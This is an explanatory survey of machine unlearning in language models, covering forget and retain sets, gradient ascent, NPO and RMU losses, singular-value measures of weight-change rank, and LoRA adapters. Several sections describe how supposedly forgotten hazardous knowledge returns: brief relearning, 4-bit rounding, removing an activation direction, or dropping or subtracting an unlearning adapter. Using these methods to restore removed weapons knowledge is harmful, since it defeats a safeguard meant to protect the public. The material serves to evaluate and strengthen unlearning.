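# The rank of unlearning weight changes and forgetting through low-rank adapters

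## Unlearning, weight differences and low-rank adapters

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. In language models, the unwanted data may be a person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Privacy law was an early motivation, particularly the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) extended unlearning from image classifiers to language models to address requests made under this right.

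The cleanest way to make a model forget data is to remove the data from the training corpus and retrain from scratch. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls this exact unlearning, because it meets the goal by definition, but says it is computationally intractable for large language models. Every new removal request would also require retraining again. Developers therefore train the finished model a little further to make it forget. *FAME* (2025) cites an estimate that this can take less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of retraining.

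A developer who adjusts a model instead of retraining it without the data gives up the guarantee that the data is gone. The adjusted model once contained the data, so someone has to check whether any of it remains. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems.

### Forget set and retain set

An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the data whose influence the method should remove, and the retain set contains data on which the model should behave as before.

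The cleanest example is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on 200 fictional authors, with twenty questions and answers about each written by GPT-4. The experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. A fair comparison also takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the authors it should keep.

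Hazardous knowledge is harder to specify, because nobody can list the documents that taught a model virology. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to approximate dangerous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. Their forget set for biology consisted of relevant research papers, and their retain set was general encyclopedia text. The resulting model lost introductory virology along with dangerous virology. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the general reason: the retain set in effect defines the forget set, since nothing else marks where forgetting should stop.

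### Losses that produce forgetting

Training lowers a number called the loss. Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses,

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain,

where λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. The retain part is usually ordinary next-word training on the retain set, or a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. The methods differ mainly in the forget part.

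Gradient ascent is ordinary training run backwards. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x. Normal training raises log π(y|x), and gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

L_GA = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set.

Jang and colleagues found that a few such updates could protect chosen passages from extraction with little damage to larger models. But this loss has no lower bound, because a probability can always get closer to zero, and the gradient stays about as large for text the model has already forgotten. The model drifts further and further from its starting point and ends up writing gibberish, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*.

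Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), puts a brake on the same push. It compares the current model with the original one, π_ref:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β).

The NPO gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a factor, 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β), where π is the current probability and π_ref is the original one. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the probability falls. With β = 1, it is 0.2 once the probability has fallen to a ninth of its original value. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. In a simple logistic model, the weights provably drift with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, and in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent.

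Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, ignores the output probabilities and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Before training, the experimenter draws a random unit vector u and keeps it fixed. At one chosen layer, with h(t) for the activation at word-piece t and h₀(t) for the same activation in the original model, the two losses are

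L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² on forget data,
L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on retain data.

The constant c sets the target's length. On forget data, later layers then receive large activations that point towards u regardless of the text's subject and contain little usable information. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25, while the score on a general knowledge test fell by one point. A single target direction might produce a very simple change in the weights, but the loss does not require one, so this needs measuring.

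### The weight delta and its singular value decomposition

Whichever loss the developer picks, the product is a new set of weight matrices. Each matrix multiplies an incoming activation vector and passes on the result. If W is such a matrix before unlearning and W′ the same matrix afterwards, the weight delta is

ΔW = W′ − W.

For an input x, the matrix's output shifts by ΔW·x.

A real ΔW has millions of entries, and a list of them explains nothing. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

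ΔW = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction q, an output direction p and a size σ, its singular value. The piece multiplies the input's component along q by σ and outputs the result along p. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, and by convention the largest piece comes first. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero size.

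A two-by-two example is small enough to do by hand. Take the ΔW with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

To find the input directions, multiply the transpose of ΔW by ΔW. The product has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 45 and the vector (1, −1) by a factor of 5, without turning either. Those two vectors, scaled to length one, are the input directions, and the singular values are the square roots, √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. For the output directions, apply ΔW itself: (1, 1) goes to (3, 9), which points along (1, 3), and (1, −1) goes to (3, −1). Multiplying out the two pieces gives

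```
[ 3  0 ]     [ 1.5  1.5 ]     [  1.5  -1.5 ]
[ 4  5 ]  =  [ 4.5  4.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

In each matrix on the right, one row is a multiple of the other, which is what rank 1 looks like.

The squares of the entries of ΔW add up to 50, as do the squares of its singular values, 45 and 5. The matrix has rank 2, but a single piece accounts for 90 per cent of its sum of squares. Counting nonzero pieces is even less informative for large trained matrices, because full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix usually leaves thousands of singular values that are tiny but not zero. Researchers therefore use measures of rank that take the sizes of the singular values into account.

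### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning may change every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap substitute, freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and r = 8, A has 8 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 8 columns. The constant α scales the update. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the update is zero when training begins.

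The full matrix has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries. The adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses these sizes to illustrate typical practice.

The saving also limits the rank of the weight change. A maps the 4096 incoming numbers to 8, and B builds the output from only those 8, so the weight delta (α/r)BA has rank 8 at most, however long the training runs. Hu and colleagues expected that this would rarely hurt performance, because they hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs a change of low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank as high as 12,288, they report that a rank of one or two can be enough. Their tasks, such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, involved learning a skill, so the results don't show that removing knowledge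 is equally simple.

A developer can keep a finished adapter separate or merge it into the model, and the difference matters a great deal for unlearning. A separate adapter stores A and B in their own small file, and the computer adds their contribution each time the model runs. In one of Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 set-ups, that file took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. To merge the adapter, the developer adds (α/r)BA to W once and stores the sum. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original.

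Hu and colleagues count being able to subtract an adapter and swap in another as an advantage. It is a weakness for forgetting, because if a developer hands out the original weights plus a separate unlearning adapter, the recipient can get the knowledge back by not loading the adapter. If the developer merges the adapter into the weights instead, the recipient has only W′ and can't subtract the adapter exactly without a copy of either it or the original weights.

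### Suppression and deletion

Unlearning can delete a stored association or merely suppress it, so that the model still stores it but doesn't output it. The model will fail a quiz on the forget set either way, so we can't distinguish the two with such a quiz. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can download open-weight models and train them further, so the difference matters most for these models.

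Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. For example, suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that date. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real model, so researchers use tests that try to recover the knowledge.

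The relearning test is the most developed of these. Deeb and Roger take facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model briefly on T, and then test it on V. Training on T cannot teach the answers to V, so any accuracy that returns on V must come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy returned with every method they tried. Older versions of the test counted how many training steps a model needed to relearn the forgotten facts themselves. That count is hard to interpret because there is no reliable baseline for how fast a model that had never known the facts would learn them.

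That baseline, a model never trained on the forget set, is the right standard for all such tests. TOFU supplies one. Nobody has such a model for knowledge from pretraining, but when the facts are unguessable, the chance score can stand in for it. Tests should also measure performance on the retain set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) define irreversible forgetting as a loss that relearning cannot repair, and require that the damage stay within the forget set. After a hundred rounds of aggressive gradient ascent, one of their models scored zero on both forget and retain data, and relearning brought it back only to about 2 per cent, so the forgetting lasted but the model lost its other abilities too.

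Rounding the weights is a cruder test, which people often run unintentionally when they store models at 4 bits per weight to save memory. Suppose the permitted values lie 0.02 apart. An original weight of 0.051 and an unlearned weight of 0.054 both become 0.06, which erases the change. *QUAIL* (2026) describes this as two weights falling into the same bucket. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models unlearned with a retain term kept 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a rise from about 13 to about 54 per cent on a benchmark of news articles. Whether a change survives rounding depends on how far individual weights moved, because each entry is rounded separately,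 so a rank-1 change spread thinly over a whole matrix can vanish just as a full-rank one can.

The last kind of test changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, removing a single direction from the activations raised accuracy on the biology questions for RMU and recovered 64 per cent of the gap for NPO. Removing random directions had no significant effect. Some other methods showed no confirmed recovery, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of RMU models, found scores barely above chance, and took this as a sign that the knowledge was unrecoverable. Deeb and Roger object that such classifiers can miss information that is still in the weights, and relearning did bring the knowledge back.

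### Three questions about the weight delta

How many independent directions does ΔW use when training can change every weight? Does forgetting trained through a LoRA adapter, which limits the rank of ΔW, survive these tests as well as forgetting from full fine-tuning? Can someone restore the knowledge by finding and subtracting ΔW, with or without the original weights?

The rank of the weight change ΔW, the spread of the change in activations and the difficulty of recovery need to be measured separately. A low-rank change isn't necessarily easier to undo, since anyone who has the original weights can reverse a change of any rank with one subtraction. The rank of ΔW also doesn't determine how widely the activations change. A rank-1 edit to an early matrix moves that matrix's output along only one line, but the nonlinear layers after it can turn that shift into different changes for different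 inputs.

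## How the rank of a weight change is measured

The measured rank of ΔW depends on how small a singular value must be before it is ignored. Researchers draw this line differently, so two papers can correctly report ranks of 2 and 900 for the same matrix. The four measures below depend only on the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ, and not on the directions of the singular vectors.

### Four measures of rank

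Exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a value of 10 and a value of one billionth each add one to the rank.

Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced in 2007 for signal processing, turns the singular values into shares of their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

aᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₘ),
effective rank = exp(−a₁ ln a₁ − a₂ ln a₂ − … − aₘ ln aₘ).

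A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of k. If those k values are unequal, the effective rank is lower. Del Giudice (2020) describes this kind of measure as the number of equally strong, perpendicular dimensions that would be equivalent to the real, unequal ones. Each singular value's share of the total is calculated from σ rather than σ², so many small values can together outweigh a few large ones.

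Stable rank is the sum of squares divided by the largest square:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₘ²) / σ₁².

The stable rank of a weight change is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. If the largest singular value is 10 and the squares add up to 190, the stable rank is 1.9, whether the remaining 90 comes from one other singular value or from a thousand.

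The 90 per cent rank is the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.9 · (σ₁² + … + σₘ²).

This is the natural measure for rebuilding or compressing the matrix, because the first k pieces of the SVD form the closest rank-k matrix in squared error. *Obliviate* (Prakash, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compress an unlearning update for a recommender system into a small adapter. The measure leaves out the last tenth of the total squared singular values and doesn't show how unevenly the first nine tenths are spread. The 90 per cent threshold is a convention. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 per cent and calls the result "effective update rank", which is a different quantity from Roy and Vetterli's effective rank.

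The two-by-two matrix worked out earlier, with singular values √45 and √5, has an exact rank of 2, an effective rank of 1.75, a stable rank of 1.11 and a 90 per cent rank of 1. These measures are close together because the matrix has only two singular values, so it can't have a long tail of small ones. In a large matrix they can differ widely.

### One spectrum through all four

Take a weight delta with one singular value of 10 and 1,000 singular values of 0.3.

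The exact rank is 1,001.

For the stable rank, the squares add up to 100 + 1,000 × 0.09 = 190. Dividing by 100 gives 1.9.

The effective rank depends on each singular value's share of the total, which is 10 + 300 = 310. The large value has a share of 0.032 and each of the thousand small ones has a share of 0.00097. The large value contributes 0.11 to the entropy of these shares and the small ones together contribute 6.72, for a total of 6.83. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, about 923.

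For the 90 per cent rank, the target is 0.9 × 190 = 171. The top piece supplies 100, and the remaining 71 takes 789 more pieces at 0.09 each, so the rank is 790.

So this matrix is low-rank by one measure and high-rank by the other three. Shrinking the tail from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the picture again:

| Measure | Tail of 0.3 | Tail of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Effective rank | 923 | 724 |
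| 90 per cent rank | 790 | 1 |
| Stable rank | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The 90 per cent rank drops sharply to 1, because the top piece now holds 100 of the 110 units and passes the threshold alone. The effective rank barely changes. Calling an update "low-rank" therefore means very little unless the author names the measure.

The measures also give different results for real updates. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a small model trains on a stronger model's feedback. In one of the models, the typical matrix had a stable rank of about 9, but the 16 largest pieces typically held only 29 per cent of the sum of squares. Stable rank is low when the top piece is large compared with the total, which can happen even when a few pieces are not enough to rebuild the matrix.

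### Rounding and noise fill the tail

Rounding alone can raise the exact rank. Here is a rank-1 matrix, and the same matrix after rounding every entry to the nearest half:

```
[ 0.2  0.4 ]                  [ 0    0.5 ]
[ 0.4  0.8 ]    rounds to     [ 0.5  1   ]
```

The second row is twice the first in the left matrix but not in the right one, so rounding has raised the rank from 1 to 2. Storing a model rounds millions of entries in this way, and there is no reason to expect the errors to line up with a few directions. Subtracting the stored weights before and after merging a rank-8 LoRA adapter will therefore usually give a ΔW with far more than 8 nonzero singular values.

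One fix is to count only singular values above a threshold, but the threshold has to be based on an estimate of the noise. Yu and colleagues set it at a hundred-thousandth of the largest singular value, and the updates still came out numerically full-rank, although in most of their distilled models the large majority of individual weights had not visibly changed. This is an old problem in statistics, which Kritchman and Nadler (2008) describe as telling small values due to signal apart from large values due to noise.

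Random matrix theory supplies the estimate. If an m by n matrix contains nothing but independent noise with standard deviation s, then for large matrices its singular values stop at an edge of about

s · (√m + √n).

A singular value clearly above the edge is unlikely to be noise of this kind. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, apply this to ordinary fine-tuning. They treat ΔW as a low-rank signal plus noise and keep only the singular values above a threshold derived by the statisticians Gavish and Donoho, which is slightly higher than the edge. The noise scale s isn't known in advance, but if the signal occupies only a few pieces, the median singular value comes from the noise and can be used to estimate s. For a square matrix, the threshold is 2.858 times the median. In one 8,192 by 3,072 matrix of a fine-tuned Llama model, 30 of the 3,072 singular values were above the threshold.

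Suppose the spectrum in the worked example belongs to a square matrix. Its median singular value is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.86, and only one singular value exceeds it. By this threshold, the matrix with an effective rank of 923 is one direction plus a lot of noise.

That reading depends on the tail being noise, which its statistical resemblance to noise doesn't prove. When Abro and Tahir deleted everything below the threshold, the models kept 97 per cent of their performance on the task they had been fine-tuned for. On benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered their scores, they regained about 81 per cent of the loss. So the tail did little for the target task but did affect performance elsewhere. In an unlearned model, a similar tail might contribute to the damage on the retain set or to the forgetting itself.

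### What to compare the number with

The rank of a weight delta can be judged by comparing it with that of a random noise matrix of the same size. For large square matrices, the noise values follow from the same theory. A 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix has an exact rank of 4,096, an effective rank of about 3,300, a 90 per cent rank of about 2,090 and a stable rank of about 1,020. A weight delta of that size with a 90 per cent rank of 2,000 is therefore almost level with noise on that measure. A stable rank of 200 is only about a fifth of the noise value, though it is much higher than a rank-8 adapter could have.

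*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model was fully fine-tuned on code, the change to one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix had a 90 per cent rank above 1,500. The paper notes that such a spectrum is not unusual, since adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar one. A rank above 1,500 does not mean that the model learned 1,500 separate things.

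The random matrix must have the same shape as ΔW. It must also have the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) if the comparison involves the singular values themselves or the model's behaviour. The norm doesn't affect the four rank measures, because multiplying every singular value by the same positive number leaves the measures unchanged.

Almost any training produces a more concentrated ΔW than noise does, so a comparison with a random matrix can show only that training took place. Testing whether unlearning is unusual requires a second comparison, with the ΔW from ordinary fine-tuning of the same model for the same number of steps.

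The length has to match for a reason that is visible in the algebra. As Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write it out, one step of plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix by

−η · G · Xᵀ,

where η is the step size, the columns of X are the inputs to the matrix, one per word-piece, and the columns of G are the matching gradients at its output. A step on 500 word-pieces can't have a rank above 500. Further steps bring new inputs and can add new directions. (Common optimisers such as Adam rescale every entry separately, which breaks the strict limit.) Biderman and colleagues duly found that rank grew as training went on. It also differed between parts of the model, so a comparison should set each matrix against its own counterpart. Unlearning runs are often very short, and a short run may have a low rank whatever its loss.

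The training data can also produce low rank. Oh and colleagues trained the same robot-control model by reinforcement learning and by imitation of demonstrations. In one small component, the weight change had a 95 per cent rank of 6 to 30 under reinforcement learning and 250 to 650 under imitation. Reinforcement learning had also fed that component only a few distinct time values, while imitation had used a continuous range. When the experimenters ran imitation on the same few values, its updates became low-rank too, so the reward signal was not needed to produce low rank. Similarly, a forget set on one narrow subject might give a concentrated ΔW under any loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same forget set is the control for this.

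### Functional rank

These measurements describe the matrix, but their purpose is to help explain the model's behaviour. Shuttleworth and colleagues computed effective ranks and concluded that those ranks could not explain the behavioural differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a weight matrix may require a higher rank than the task does.

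Functional rank measures behaviour directly. The experimenter takes the original weights W, adds back only the k largest pieces of the delta,

Wₖ = W + σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + σₖpₖqₖᵀ,

does the same for every matrix that unlearning changed, and tests the resulting model. The functional rank is the smallest k at which it forgets as much as the fully unlearned model, within a stated tolerance. (Truncated subtraction, a recovery method, starts from the unlearned weights and takes pieces away.)

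This number can differ from every spectral measure, because a piece shifts the output by its singular value times the input's component along q. Consider a delta with four pieces and a typical forget-set activation:

| Singular value | Input along q | Shift in output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The exact rank is 4, the effective rank is 1.6, and the stable rank and the 90 per cent rank are both about 1. If the shift of 15 causes the forgetting, the functional rank is 3. The two largest pieces hold 99.9 per cent of the sum of squares but have almost no effect on this text. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) similarly warns that truncated SVD can discard small weights that are crucial because they meet highly active inputs. Functional rank can also overstate how many directions the forgetting needs, because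 it adds pieces in order of size. In this example, the third piece alone would be enough to cause the forgetting.

Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) in effect published functional-rank curves in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, although their aim was to save disk space. They fine-tuned a small language model on eight tasks and kept between 8 and 256 pieces of each delta. To come within half a point of the full score, the model needed 16 pieces for judging whether a sentence answers a question and 256 for spotting duplicate questions. A tolerance of one point halves these figures to 8 and 128, so the tolerance has to be reported as part of the result.

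Rescaling also affects what a test can show. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the top piece of an update and enlarges it until its norm equals that of the whole delta. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) does the same. The enlargement factor is the square root of the stable rank, so it is 1.4 for the worked spectrum but 10 for a delta with a stable rank of 100. A rescaled test shows that a direction can produce the behaviour when amplified, which is a weaker finding than showing that the piece produces it at its actual size. A rescaled test can still fail, however. Yu and colleagues kept the top 1 per cent of pieces and matched the norm, and this reproduced the reasoning gains of distillation but failed for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

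Measurements of functional rank should also include a random control. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and restored only part of the weight change. A chosen subset of the changed weights recovered 48 to 82 per cent of the improvement in loss, depending on the setting, but random subsets of the same size recovered 26 to 61 per cent. For functional rank, the matching control is k pieces drawn at random from the weight change, tested both at their own norm and rescaled to the norm of the top k.

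For unlearning, the hardest choice is which behaviour counts as forgetting. Accuracy on a multiple-choice quiz can't fall much below chance, so a few pieces of the delta may be enough to bring it down to that level, and the rest then appear to do nothing. Those other pieces could still make the knowledge harder to relearn. Checking this requires running the relearning test on both Wₖ and the fully unlearned model. The functional rank may be much higher for the relearning test than for the quiz.

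## Whether unlearning updates are low-rank

A common claim is that full fine-tuning on an unlearning loss produces a low-rank ΔW, so a LoRA adapter, which can only make low-rank changes, would lose nothing by comparison. It seems plausible because unlearning can look like a small task. The forget set may hold forty questions about two invented authors, training may last thirteen steps, and RMU pushes all its forget-set activations towards a single direction.

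The way a training step is computed favours low-rank weight changes. For language models, though, the limit this places on rank is much looser than it first appears, and the usual optimiser loosens it further.

### How a training step adds directions

The previous section gave the gradient for one step as G · Xᵀ. With x for a word-piece's input to the matrix and g for the matching gradient at its output, the gradient from a batch of T word-pieces is

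g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + g_T x_Tᵀ.

Plain gradient descent adds one rank-1 term to ΔW for each token it processes, so the rank of ΔW can't exceed the total number of tokens processed.

More passes over the same data may not raise this limit. If training changes nothing before a given matrix, each pass brings the same x vectors with new g vectors. Every row of ΔW is still a combination of the same inputs, so the rank of ΔW can't exceed the number of word-pieces in the data, however many passes training makes. RMU's original set-up comes close to this case, because it trains only three layers and the inputs to the lowest of them never change. When training changes every layer, the inputs change too, and each pass can add new directions to ΔW.

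In practice, counting word-pieces gives a useful limit on rank only for very small forget sets, such as one sentence. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 13 steps to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget two authors from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and about 125 steps to forget twenty, with 32 questions per step. Activations in this model have 2,048 entries, so its attention and feed-forward matrices have rank at most 2,048. If a question and its answer come to 60 word-pieces, one step covers 1,920 word-pieces of forget text, and a retain term of the same size doubles that to 3,840, so a single step could produce a full-rank update.

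Real gradients can still be concentrated, because the terms in the sum may resemble one another. Take two word-pieces with the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are nearly the same, and the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common. Their two terms add up to

```
[ 10   1 ]
[ 10  -1 ]
```

The squared singular values are 200 and 2. The exact rank is 2, but the stable rank is only 1.01 because the larger value makes up 99 per cent of the sum. A thousand word-pieces whose inputs shared a large common part would also give a stable rank near 1, despite a high exact rank. The argument from outer products therefore makes a low stable rank plausible when the forget texts are alike, but gives little reason to expect a low exact rank.

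### What raises the rank

Extra steps raise the limit, but the optimiser can have a larger effect, and it acts from the first step.

Most unlearning runs use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Choi and colleagues point out that without its running averages and its weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights), AdamW reduces to

W ← W − η · sign(gradient),

so every entry moves by the same amount η, up or down. Applied to the gradient above, this gives

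```
[ 1   1 ]
[ 1  -1 ]
```

with two equal singular values. The stable rank has gone from 1.01 to 2, the most a two-by-two matrix can have.

The effect can be far larger in a big matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 gradient whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½ has rank 2, because it is the sum of a matrix that varies only by row and one that varies only by column. The matrix of its signs, which is +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it, has an exact rank of 4,096. A simple formula for the sign matrix's singular values gives an effective rank of about 380, a 90 per cent rank of 4 and a stable rank of about 2.5. One step therefore turns a rank-2 gradient into a full-rank change, although two of the four measures are still below 5. A gradient of exactly rank 1 stays at rank 1, since the sign of a product is the product of the signs. Real AdamW steps also mix in earlier gradients, so they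 don't follow this pattern exactly.

A retain loss adds its own gradient to the forget gradient, and the ranks of the two can add up. It also changes the small singular values in a way that matters for interpreting them. Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, write the combined gradient as G_f + G_r, the forget part plus the retain part. For one of its input directions v, with singular value σ,

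σ² = ‖G_f v‖² + ‖G_r v‖² + 2a · ‖G_f v‖ · ‖G_r v‖,

where a is the cosine of the angle between G_f v and G_r v. If σ is only a tenth of ‖G_f v‖ + ‖G_r v‖, then a must be −0.98 or lower, so the two losses push in almost exactly opposite directions. A forget push of 5 and a retain push of −4.9 leave 0.1. A small singular value can also mean that both pushes are weak. But it does mean that the tail of an unlearning gradient isn't automatically noise: some of it may come from conflict between forgetting and retaining.

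Rounding is the last influence, and in a short run it can be as large as the update itself. Near 0.02, adjacent values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, are about 0.00012 apart. For NPO on the two-author split, Choi and colleagues' best AdamW learning rate peaked at 0.00001. Thirteen steps of that size in the same direction would move a weight by 0.00013, or about one gap. The real movement is usually smaller because the learning rate starts low and falls to zero. Saving the model in bfloat16 would return many such weights to their starting values and move others by a full gap. A rank computed from two 16-bit checkpoints of such a run would therefore largely reflect the rounding.

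### What ordinary fine-tuning shows

The first measurements were of ordinary fine-tuning, and they went against the low-rank hypothesis behind LoRA. Biderman and colleagues measured their code-trained model at eight points, up to 20 billion word-pieces. The 90 per cent ranks grew during training, but they were already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks at the first point, after 250 million word-pieces. Feed-forward matrices had higher ranks than attention matrices, and the first and last layers seemed to have lower ranks than the middle ones.

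This result doesn't settle the question for unlearning, though people sometimes cite it as if it did, mainly because the scales differ so much. Assuming 60 tokens per question, Choi and colleagues' longer run on the small Llama model covers about 480,000 tokens, including retain data, and the shorter one about 50,000. Biderman and colleagues first measured rank after training on 500 times as much text as the longer run. They also caution that they measured rank only for this kind of continued pretraining, and that training on instructions and answers might give lower ranks. Finding that full fine-tuning reaches a high-rank solution also does not rule out a low-rank one that would work as well.

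Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small older language model, on a more modest task: judging whether one sentence follows from another. The full fine-tuning updates consistently had an effective rank above 400. RoBERTa's activations have 768 entries, and a square noise matrix of that width has an effective rank of about 620. So the updates were more concentrated than noise, but their rank was still far higher than a typical adapter's.

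Their LoRA runs are more instructive because they show that a training setting can change an update's effective rank by a factor of two or more. An adapter with r = 768 has no real rank limit in a model of this width, but its update had an effective rank of only a little over 100 in some matrices when they set the scaling constant α to 2r, and consistently below 50 when they set α to 8. The task and the maximum rank stayed the same, while the factor α/r in front of the update fell from 2 to about 0.01. A low effective rank in a finished update therefore can't be read as the number of directions the task needs.

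The rank of the gradients during training also doesn't settle whether the final update is low-rank. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) reports that when adapters were trained on sequences of tasks, their gradient matrices had an effective rank near 1, whatever the adapter's nominal rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues' finished updates had much higher effective ranks. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the two results are compatible, since many rank-1 steps in different directions can add up to a high-rank update.

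### The structure of unlearning gradients

Two papers from 2026 look at unlearning itself, and both concentrate on the individual steps.

Choi and colleagues examined how the entries of the gradient vary together during unlearning. A full table of these relationships, the covariance, would be too large to work with for a matrix with millions of entries, so they tested whether two small tables, one for the input side of the matrix and one for the output side, could reproduce it. For gradient ascent with a retain term, the best pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the true covariance at every depth they measured. The estimates that AdamW and a similar optimiser use, which treat each entry separately, had a similarity near zero. Choi and colleagues describe this structure as independent of loss and depth, but the evidence for this is limited, because they tested NPO and RMU at only one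 early layer and the match for NPO was weaker.

This would be expected from a sum of outer products, where each term pairs one output vector with one input vector, but it does not imply low rank. A random noise matrix with correlated rows and columns can be full-rank even when its covariance factors exactly into a row covariance and a column covariance.

The same caution applies to the paper's plot of the NPO runs in weight space, which shows each run's path on a plane whose two axes are the directions along which the weights moved most. Even if the whole path lay in that plane, ΔW could still have a rank higher than 2, because each axis is itself a full matrix that can have any rank.

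Choi and colleagues then used the structure to change the training. Where the gradient is σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …, their ideal "spectral" step replaces every nonzero σ with 1. All directions in the gradient then count equally, so the stable rank of the step equals its exact rank, the highest value it can have. In practice they use three optimisers that approximate this step, because a full SVD at every step would take too much computation. On TOFU, the closest approximation matched or beat AdamW with every loss. When the smaller Llama model was trained with NPO to forget ten authors, a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness rose from 0.54 to 0.67, against 0.72 for a model that had never trained on those authors. At the end of a relearning test, the spectral versions also revealed less of the forgotten text than the standard ones under all three losses.

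Bai and colleagues did nearly the reverse, computing the SVD of the gradient at every step and deleting the components with the smallest singular values, where they reasoned that forgetting and retaining conflict. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they kept the top 20 per cent of components in three kinds of attention matrix and used a simpler filter on individual entries elsewhere. They tested this filtering with two unlearning methods and three sizes of forget set from TOFU. The average of the usefulness and forgetting scores rose in five of the six cases and fell slightly in the other, with a mean gain of 0.0125.

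Boosting the weak directions and deleting them each improved results on TOFU. The two papers cannot be compared directly because they use different models, baselines and scores. Bai and colleagues' gains are also small. I don't think either result is evidence about how many directions forgetting needs.

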